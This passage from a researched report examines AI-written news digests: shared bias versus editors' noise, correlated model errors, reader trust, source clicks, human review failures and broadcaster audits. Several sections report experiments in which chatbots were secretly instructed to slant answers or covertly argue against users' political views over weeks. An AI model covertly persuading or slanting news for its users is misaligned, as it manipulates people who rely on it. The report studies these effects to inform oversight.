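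This doesn't prove that the owners of AI companies have more influence on average than the owners of news organizations. The evidence is mostly about one company, and users who dislike Grok's politics can switch to another chatbot, just as readers can change newspapers. The owner of a newspaper or a television group like Sinclair also controls what reporters investigate, which a chatbot's owner without reporters can't do. But a chatbot's owner can change how the chatbot treats every outlet's reporting, including that of competitors.

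### One reader and a whole public

Suppose we can measure how far a digest leans from an agreed yardstick, with errors to the left negative and errors to the right positive. If *b* is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the noise (its typical size), the expected squared error of one digest is

> b² + σ²

Squaring makes large errors count more and prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling when we average over many days. Now take the average of N editors' digests on the same day. If the editors have a common bias *b* and the noise in any two digests has correlation ρ, the expected squared error of that average is

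> b² + σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The correlation is 0 if the editors' daily mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same ones. We get the noise term by pairing every editor with every editor, including themselves. The N pairings of an editor with themselves contribute σ² each, and the other N(N − 1) contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the total by N² gives the formula.

In an example with invented numbers, the editors have no bias and a noise of 1, while the model has a bias of 0.5 and a noise of 0.2.

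| | Editors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One digest | 0² + 1² = 1 | 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29 |
| Average of 20 digests with unrelated noise | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.5² + 0.2²/20 ≈ 0.25 |

Someone who reads a single digest is better off with the model, because its small, steady bias does less harm than an editor's large, erratic mistakes. Across 20 digests, however, the public is better off with 20 different editors, because their mistakes mostly cancel out, while the model's bias is the same in every digest and averaging doesn't remove it. Even four unrelated editors would do slightly better than the model (0.25 versus 0.26).

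The editors lose this advantage if they make similar mistakes. With 20 editors, the two sides are level when

> (1 + 19ρ) / 20 = 0.252, so ρ ≈ 0.21

This means that about a fifth of the variance in the editors' errors comes from something they share.

Switching to the model can be better for each news site but worse for the public. Each of the 20 sites can cut its expected error from 1 to 0.29 by switching, but if they all switch, the error of their average rises from 0.05 to about 0.25. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisy, independent judgements would.

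The assumption that models have less noise is realistic. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that model-written book reviews were overwhelmingly positive and varied much less in sentiment than human ones. It is less realistic to assume that editors as a group are unbiased, given the profession's preference for crime and bad news. If the editors' common bias were more than about 0.45, the model would do better than even 20 editors whose noise was unrelated.

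The formula also treats the public as if everyone read the average digest. If half the public reads a digest that leans far left and the other half reads one that leans far right, nobody has read a neutral digest even though the average is neutral. Errors cancel only to the extent that people read several outlets, talk to people who read different ones, or contribute to a joint decision such as an election.

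### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Biases may also partly cancel when the public uses several models. If half the public used a model with a bias of 0.5 and half used one with a bias of −0.3, the average bias would be 0.1, and its square only 0.01. The opposite leans of Grok and GPT in the election study would reduce the public's average bias in this way. It would also help that different models cite few of the same sources, though many of those sources repeat the same agency reports.

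On general-knowledge questions, different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. On a harder set of questions with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models in general. Competing products may therefore become more alike as they improve.

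Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used models to choose applicants for interview, a task closer to choosing news. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly assigned model, about 20% got none. Twenty model-edited digests could likewise all leave out the same story. Random choice is an unfair comparison, though, because some applicants are a poor match for the job and some stories don't belong in any digest.

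Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.77 also overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured every error against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered roughly 50% to every question would both be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if they worked independently.

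Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a related objection to the multiple-choice results, that models may make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer. When they allowed for the difficulty of each answer option, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the result also depended on which models they included. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when compared only with each other, but visibly alike when the analysis included other companies' models. The method attributes any mistake that all the included models share to the difficulty of the question. They conclude that the data can't show whether the models are independent or too similar for the method to detect the similarity.

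For news readers, why models share a mistake matters less than whether editors would share it too. If every model misreads a complicated court ruling in the same way, the errors don't cancel, even if the ruling's difficulty caused them. To test whether editors would do the same, researchers would need to give the same stories to models and editors and compare the correlations in their errors. None of these studies did that, and their questions were not about news.

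### How much newsrooms copy one another

Newsrooms have their own sources of shared error. Many outlets print the same wire-service report, so the agency's mistakes appear in all of them. Reporters who follow the same campaign or trial also compare notes, and their editors dislike missing a story that a rival has. Their coverage becomes similar as a result, which critics call pack journalism.

A lasting preference that all editors share counts as bias in the formula, while a mistake they share on a particular day raises the correlation, ρ. The New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News all overcover murder to a similar degree, which is an example of bias. Local television stations that repeat the police's vague account of a shooting make a correlated error. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found evidence that stations do this, but ρ can't be calculated from their figures.

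The half-million scripted articles in Chinese newspapers are an extreme case. A government directive led both commercial and party papers to run them, so a reader would have gained little on those subjects by buying a second paper. The correlation must be lower where the press is free, but a correlation of only about 0.21 is enough for the model to match the editors in the example. Spiro's range for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, includes that value, but it shouldn't be applied directly to editors, who read one another's work every day and may be more alike.

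The source of the correlation also matters. If twenty editors repeat an agency's mistake, a model that summarises the agency's report will probably repeat it too. If all of the correlation of 0.21 came from wire copy, adding the same error to the model's digests would raise its average squared error from about 0.25 to 0.46, while the editors' would stay at 0.25. The model would match the editors at a correlation of 0.21 only if it avoided the errors they share. It might avoid some, for example by reading a court document that every reporter had ignored, but it has no such advantage on stories that it and the editors get from the same agency.

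### Finding and fixing a shared bias

A bias that appears in every digest is easier to measure than twenty editors' separate mistakes, and one correction can reach every reader. In the example, the operator would have to reduce the model's bias from 0.5 to about 0.22 to match 20 unrelated editors. No training course could remove most of the editors' noise as quickly as the operator could make that change. A correction can be fast when the cause is a single public sentence, as it was with the instruction about Musk and Trump.

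Other causes are harder to find. Reading Grok 4's published instructions would not have revealed that it searched for Musk's posts, and the election researchers found instructions that ordinary users could not see. A bias from the training text is also harder to remove. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily undo the effect of particular texts without damaging the model.

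A mistake in a central correction can also reach every user at once. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's instructions in May 2025, and Grok repeated the claim in public until the company disabled the line. An editor who added the same claim to a story would have affected one newspaper, and a colleague might have stopped the story before it was printed.

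## How readers judge and are influenced by model-written news

The harm a shared bias does depends on how readers judge it. Readers who assume that a model is politically neutral will not correct for a slant in its summaries.

### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic, which Sundar described in 2008, is the mental shortcut of taking a machine's output as objective because machines seem to have no opinions or motives. Someone who relies on it might trust a chatbot's account of the Norbridge fare vote more than the local paper's without comparing the two.

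Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an argument against their own position when they thought AI had written it. They were also more willing to share it and felt less hostile towards the other side. Readers may suspect a person who argues for the other party of having an agenda, and be less suspicious of a program.

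Research on news mostly finds that readers prefer work by human journalists. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and both found a small preference of this kind. This may be partly because of how people interpret the label "AI-generated". Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were sceptical of headlines with that label, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that no person had been involved.

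### AI labels and partisan outlets

Zoizner and colleagues tested whether the machine heuristic could compete with partisanship; for example, whether a Republican who distrusts the left-leaning channel MSNBC might prefer a machine to it. In September 2024 they recruited 2,011 people in the United States online for a conjoint experiment, in which people see pairs of items that differ at random in several ways, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each difference separately.

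Each participant saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Half of the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The posts varied in five ways:

- the outlet: Fox News, CBS News, MSNBC or an invented "AI News" that supposedly worked without people
- the author: a named journalist, AI or nobody
- the headline's political lean
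- the subject: abortion, immigration, veterans or infrastructure
- the number of likes, comments and shares

The same headline could appear with a journalist's name or an AI label, so differences in writing couldn't explain the results.

| Outlet | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| On the participant's own side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| On the opposing side | 40% | 42% |

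An outlet that made no difference would score 50%. The 23-point gap in trust between friendly outlets and "AI News" shrank to 15 points when the researchers controlled for the other attributes. The raw gap is probably larger because Fox never carried a pro-Democratic headline and MSNBC never carried a pro-Republican one, so readers never saw unwelcome news from a friendly outlet. The small differences between "AI News" and the opposing outlets were not statistically significant. The results were similar for divisive and less divisive subjects. Even people who said they trusted AI rated "AI News" no better than the opposing side's outlets.

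"AI News" was at a disadvantage because it was unknown and the other three outlets are famous. The author labels allow a fairer comparison because an AI label could appear under any outlet. Compared with an AI label, a journalist's name made people 11 percentage points more likely to trust a post and 10 points more likely to choose to read it.

When a post said that AI had written the article, participants still trusted outlets on their own side more, but they no longer preferred to read them. The label made news from those outlets less attractive, so the result doesn't show that AI can draw people towards the other side's news. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

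These results matter most to a newspaper deciding whether to label its articles as AI-written. They are less informative about a browser or search page, where the summary appears without the reader choosing it over Fox News. Readers may also miss a small label, and if they don't know a text is AI-written, they can't distrust it for that reason.

### Rating bias in the text itself

For *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) picked 11 news articles from 2023 and 2024, mostly on politics and social issues. GPT-4o edited each one and also wrote a new article on the same topic. Six people then rated all 33 texts on scales from −3 to 3, without knowing where each came from.

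| Average change from the original | AI-edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Political lean (negative = left) | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Treatment of racial minorities (positive = more supportive) | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Treatment of gender groups (positive = more supportive) | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Tone (positive = warmer) | +0.05 | +0.49 |
| Perceived factuality | +0.30 | −0.41 |

The average political changes were tiny, partly because left-leaning articles tended to move right and right-leaning ones left. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi conclude that the model pulls articles towards neutrality. They warn that this can be harmful in stories about human rights, because the model may tone down the people affected along with the hostility towards them.

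The most important result for a newsroom is that articles edited by GPT-4o seemed more factual to readers than the originals. GPT-4o usually made only small changes and had no way to check the facts. If smoother prose makes a claim more believable, a model could make an inaccurate article more convincing without adding any errors.

The evidence for all of this is thin, however. The researchers tested articles with positive and negative original ratings separately, which made 20 tests. Only two had p-values below 0.05, and about one would do so by chance if the model had no effect. Neither was for the apparent increase in factuality. Some of the movement towards neutral may also be regression to the mean. An article that gets an unusually extreme first rating will tend to get a milder one next time, even if the text stays the same.

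A language model that rated the same texts matched people's political rating for only 7 of the 33, a published accuracy of 21.2%, and it rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning. Exact matches are hard on a seven-point scale, and GPT-5.2 did much better in the browser audit by Xia and colleagues. Still, readers may not find summaries neutral just because a model rated them neutral.

### Noticing a bias and being moved by it

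A reader who recognises a slant may still be influenced by it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, discuss political questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and participants didn't know it might be biased.

In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, before and after asking the model about them. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more favourable to conservative policies than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less favourable to them. Most people began by asking what the subject was, much as they would with a search engine.

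In the second task, participants divided a city's remaining funds among four services. They submitted an initial allocation, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final one. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
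| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are large changes after an average of about five messages. The three versions of the model used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values, but framed the choice differently, with more emphasis on security in the conservative version, for example, and more on fairness in the liberal one. A digest can frame stories in the same way without stating an opinion.

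Afterwards, 54% of the participants who had used a biased model said it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions and budgets moved about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed. Awareness may still help, because fewer than 200 people used a biased model and the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Those who noticed the bias may also have differed from the rest in other ways. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly less affected in some comparisons.

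For a daily digest, the experiment mainly shows that party loyalty doesn't reliably protect readers from a slant, at least on unfamiliar subjects. It can't show how large the effect of a slanted digest would be, because the models were instructed to take a side and Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect. Nearly half of the participants also asked for the model's opinion on the budget, whereas a reader skimming eight news items hasn't asked for advice.

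For human editors, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican when it entered American cable television in 1996. The channel was openly partisan and people could watch it for hours a day, so the estimate is a better guide to what a strongly slanted model might do than to the effect of a slight slant.

### One-sided summaries of balanced results

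*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the situation of a digest reader, because its participants only read. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which was told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

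The summaries contained only information from the results, but they still moved people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Attitudes moved in favour of the product or practice when the summaries gave its benefits and against it when they gave its harms. People who read opposite summaries therefore ended up almost 0.8 points apart. The model in the purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues also influenced people without inventing any facts.

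Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries influenced attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though the difference was clear only for harms. If the same holds for news, a digest that leads with a threat would have more influence than one that leads with an improvement, which would compound editors' preference for bad news.

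Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the subject and on those who trusted AI more. Trust in AI also made some difference to the effect of summaries of harms, which modestly supports the machine heuristic. The experiment didn't include a human-written summary, so an equally one-sided one by an editor might have had the same effect.

These summaries were also much more slanted than an ordinary digest, since they left out one side completely. If influence grew in proportion to slant, a summary with a tenth of the slant would move attitudes by about 0.04 points, but nobody has tested this. Participants saw only one page of results and couldn't open them. They answered the questions straight afterwards, so the effect may have faded by the next day, or may have grown with daily repetition.

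### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on repetition comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a study of 3,160 people who were given a chatbot to use for eight weeks. A randomly chosen group got a version that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The others got an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

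| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The single conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. This fits other evidence that AI is persuasive in debate, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). But Velez and colleagues argue that experiments that assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics. The same objection applies to Fisher and colleagues, who required at least three messages in each task.

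This is reassuring about a slightly slanted digest. If deliberate argument over eight weeks moves opinion by one point, a mild lean that nobody intended might well do less. Even if the effect kept growing at the same rate for a year, which is a pessimistic assumption, it would reach only

> 0.034 × 52 / 8 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

or less than that of the one open conversation.

However, a digest could be more influential than this chatbot. The chatbot could address the policy only when it came up, whereas a digest can cover the same subject every morning. A digest can also influence which subjects the reader thinks about. An experiment on opinions about one policy would not detect, for example, that a reader had come to see crime as the country's main problem. The experiment also covered only one economic policy, so its result may not hold for other subjects, such as the health questions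 in the study by Xu and colleagues.

The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, while a digest with a shared bias would push everyone the same way. A shift of one percentage point is too small for a reader to notice, but across an electorate it could decide a close referendum.

Open persuasion may not have needed a live conversation to be so effective. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI and found that tailoring the message to the person, or letting people discuss it with the model, added little to the effect of a single generic message. If conversation adds little, the important difference is between an explicit argument and a passing slant, and a news digest could persuade readers by printing an openly one-sided case.

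### Labels and warnings

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of advance disclosure on 60 British policy issues. Telling participants that they were talking to AI made little difference. Telling them that the chatbot meant to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced its influence by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 issues. The statistical method pulls the estimates for separate issues towards one another, so the effect may vary more between issues than the estimates do.

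In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views and, as the title indicates, this gave some protection. Both studies randomly assigned the warning, so they are better evidence about the effect of awareness than Fisher and colleagues' comparison of people who happened to notice the bias with those who did not. The timing of the warning may also matter, since someone who expects persuasion can weigh each claim as it comes.

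A similar warning is hard to write for a news digest. An operator can disclose an instruction to favour one party, but may not know about a lean that comes from the training text, which no one intended. Readers can't tell from "AI can make mistakes" which way the mistakes lean. A warning such as "In tests, this model's summaries softened praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats" would be more useful, but the operator would have to repeat the tests for every new version.

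Newsrooms also worry that disclosing AI use will reduce readers' trust. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. They found that disclosure does not always reduce trust, so the amount of detail matters. Forty people are too few to settle how much detail is best.

### Readers seldom open the sources

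Links to the original articles are supposed to let readers check a summary, but few people use them. The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's model-written summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages.

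| Next action | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google tends to show them for questions with short answers, and people who ask such questions have less reason to click. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but those are rough measures of what someone wanted. The researchers collected the search pages in April, after the visits, so some pages may have changed. They counted clicks on only the first three cited sources. The data cover all searches, not just news. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who used chatbots for news reported clicking much more often, though their reports may not match what they did.

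A randomised experiment at the Washington Post avoids the problem of comparing different questions. When readers searched its site in October and November 2024, the newspaper showed some of them an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five of its own articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the behaviour of 37,561 readers. Those with AI answers opened a cited article after about 14% of searches. This rate is far higher than on Google, perhaps because people who search a newspaper's site have come to read its articles.

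The answers still replaced some reading. Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, more than the cited articles made up for, and readers took in 18% less from articles per search. But they also searched 29% more often:

> 0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06

so each reader's total article consumption rose by about 6%. The paper kept those extra searches on its own site. A chatbot that draws on many publishers could keep the follow-up questions for itself and send the publishers nothing.

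Lee and colleagues also found that readers with AI answers encountered a wider range of topics and had more topics in common, whereas the German homepage algorithm narrowed what people read. But the increase in common topics depends on counting every displayed answer as something the reader consumed. Among the articles people opened, the most widely read topics reached 37% of readers without AI answers and 35% of readers with them. The researchers inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited and did not measure what readers learned or believed.

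Even at the Washington Post, most searches didn't lead readers to a cited article, so most readers would not have caught a quotation credited to the wrong person. Prajod and Cools found in interviews that interest in the topic was the main reason participants checked sources, ahead of trust. Readers are therefore least likely to check stories that don't interest them, which are often the ones they know least about.

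## What human oversight of model-written news can correct

Few readers open the sources, so someone else has to find most of the mistakes in model-written news. Most newsrooms give this job to an editor who approves each item before publication. Some also check samples afterwards, write rules for a model to apply, or have a model check what people have written. An editor's final read can catch a wrong name, but it is poorly suited to catching a bias that shows only across hundreds of items.

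### Approving each item

In Norbridge, the model might draft a two-sentence item from the reporter's five-sentence story. An editor would then compare the draft with the story, correct it and approve it for publication under the site's name. The news site Cleveland.com has created a job around a similar process. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the site's editor wanted an "AI rewrite specialist" who would have a chatbot turn reporters' material into articles and then fact-check them.

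An editor who checks a draft against the original story can catch a wrong figure, a misattributed quotation or a headline that goes beyond the facts. Without the original, the editor can't tell what the model left out. Summary B of the fare story, with one point for each side, looks balanced to anyone who doesn't know that nurses and cleaners queued to object. Even a careful comparison with the source won't reveal a story that the model left off the list, or a bias made up of many small choices that are each defensible.

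Newsroom policies rely heavily on this kind of approval. In the policies quoted in AllSides' *How News Sources Are Using AI* (2026), the Guardian requires human oversight of generative AI, and the Washington Times has editors approve everything from its "AI News Desk". None of the quoted passages specifies what the editor should compare the text with. The New York Times lets reporters use AI to draft headlines and search-engine text for published articles. Headlines take seconds to approve, but they frame the story for people who read no further.

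### Mistakes that got past journalists

McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to make new versions of its reporters' articles for different audiences. The company tells journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026, McClatchy's Sacramento Bee used it on a story about allegations of sexual assault against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different accusers.

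The reporters behind the original article had reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, but missed the mistake, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). After someone noticed it, the paper removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against its own policy. A McClatchy executive said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

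The people best qualified to check the text did check it. CJR suggests that the tool had added to their work, because they now had to look for errors they would never have made themselves. They may also have read the sentence as they knew it should be, as writers often do when proofreading their own work.

In the same month, the New York Times skipped a simpler check, comparing a quotation with the speech. On 14 April it published an article by its Canada bureau chief that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, calling politicians who had changed parties turncoats. The words came from an AI tool's summary of Poilievre's views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. The Times replaced them on 1 May, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In its editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times wrote that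 the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. An editor who read only the article would have seen a plausible quotation in a senior colleague's work, so a second reading probably wouldn't have helped.

An older case shows roughly how much editing can miss. The technology site CNET published 77 financial explainers drafted by its own AI tool and then expanded and edited by its editors. After one drew criticism in January 2023 for factual errors, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026). Only a small number needed substantial correction, and other faults were as minor as an incomplete company name. But the editors found far more errors during the audit than they had while preparing the articles for publication.

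### Overworked and trusting reviewers

The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost all the newsrooms saw human review as their main safeguard, but it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly in charge of responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said the work fell on middle managers who already had too much to do. Scroll, an Indian news site, now limits how much AI-assisted text it expects staff to review because the close reading was tiring them out.

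Even a good reviewer lets errors through if there are enough of them. Suppose that one item in four contains an error and that the editor catches 80% of the errors. The share of published items with an error is then

> 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05

or one in twenty. A daily digest of eight items would contain an error about every two and a half days.

The 80% figure is invented, and there is little evidence on which to base a better one. *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, finds that researchers have paid little attention to how newsrooms evaluate these tools. The center's director lists the effectiveness of human review among the questions that still need study. A newsroom could estimate its own figure by planting known errors in test drafts and counting how many its editors find.

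Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2026 working paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania describe "cognitive surrender", in which people leave the judgement, the effort and the responsibility to AI. According to the Reuters Institute, the 1,372 participants in their three studies adopted AI answers even when these were deliberately wrong, and still became more confident. An editor with professional habits and the source open might do better, but Shaw and Nave expect people to defer most when the output is fluent and sounds confident, as model-written news usually does.

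European law now gives publishers another reason to have someone review model-written text, but not necessarily to review it carefully. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Because readers distrust text labelled as AI-generated, a publisher can gain from a quick review that makes the label unnecessary. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups on the EU's code of practice for such text, doubts that the exemption will work well. She told the Reuters Institute that it is very easy not to open the citations.

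### Apple's news alerts

In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone notification that had appeared under the BBC's name. The notification falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple's software had condensed several BBC alerts into one short summary on the phone.

BBC journalists had written the original alerts, but nobody at the BBC or Apple read the combined version before it reached readers. The BBC couldn't correct it afterwards either, because the text existed only on people's phones. Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications its software had summarised. Readers would then have known whom to blame, but they would still have seen the false headline. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. Having someone approve each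 summary would have been impractical because the feature writes a different one for each phone, but Apple could have tested the feature on a large sample of real news alerts before releasing it, and let publishers opt out.

Publishers have had similar trouble with their own products. Bloomberg began adding AI summaries to its articles in January 2025, and The Washington Times (2025) found that by late March Bloomberg had removed the summaries from at least 20 stories after publication. An error rate can't be calculated from this without the total number of summaries. According to MediaPost, an AI tool at Politico updated its live summaries so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and it put factual and spelling errors on the home page. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that The Daily Beast tried using AI for something close to a digest,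 150-word summaries of news stories, and that an error got through despite safeguards.

The Cronkite School's *A Field Report* examines 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Summaries and chatbots for readers proved far more vulnerable to errors and reputational damage than tools for staff. Some of that difference must arise because outsiders rarely hear about a bad summary that stayed inside the newsroom.

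### Checking samples

An auditor works from a batch of items instead of a single draft. In Norbridge, the auditor might draw 200 digest items at random from the past year, compare each with its source, and record every error and which side it favours. The auditor would also measure patterns that no single item can show, such as how often the mayor gets the last word. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that some biases are visible only at scale. For example, a preference for male pronouns can be seen across 10,000 translated texts but not in a single one.

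The number of items an auditor needs depends on the size of the bias. Suppose a model softens a share p₁ of the articles that praise one party and p₂ of those that praise the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about this many articles of each kind:

> n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, the average rates were about 41% for articles praising Republicans and 35% for articles praising Democrats. Detecting that gap takes roughly 1,000 articles of each kind. Edge's rates were 53% and 37%, so about 150 of each would be enough. An editor who approves eight items a day, few of them about party politics, is unlikely to notice either gap.

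Auditing can find a steady lean more easily than approval can, but it happens after readers have seen the items, and a sample of 200 will probably miss a rare but libellous mistake. The results also depend on the auditor's own idea of balance.

### The BBC and EBU studies

The best-known audits of this kind come from public broadcasters. In the first, published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the subjects found significant issues in 51% of the answers. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 13% of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

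The second study, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), was much larger. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages. ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-4o, and Gemini's was 2.5 Flash. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%.

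| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini did poorly mostly because of its sourcing. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of its answers. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% made a claim about sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. One answer credited its main points to CBC News and then listed five sources, none of them CBC. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The report suggests that Gemini was crediting the broadcaster without using its material. Most people don't ask for a particular outlet, so the sourcing rates may not apply to ordinary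 questions.

Significant problems with quotations appeared again, in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any. Perplexity changed a trade union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the leader had used a stronger word.

A reviewer needs to read the source to catch errors of context. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Checking that the numbers 25 and 219 appeared in the source would not have revealed the error.

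The assistants improved. In the BBC's comparison of its own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the first round used paid versions of some products. The assistants also refused fewer questions than before, 0.5% compared with 3%, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they compete with these products for readers and some are suing AI companies. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists were stricter. Nobody rated answers by journalists to the same questions, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than people. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited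 the 45% figure in July 2026, although the companies had replaced the models by then.

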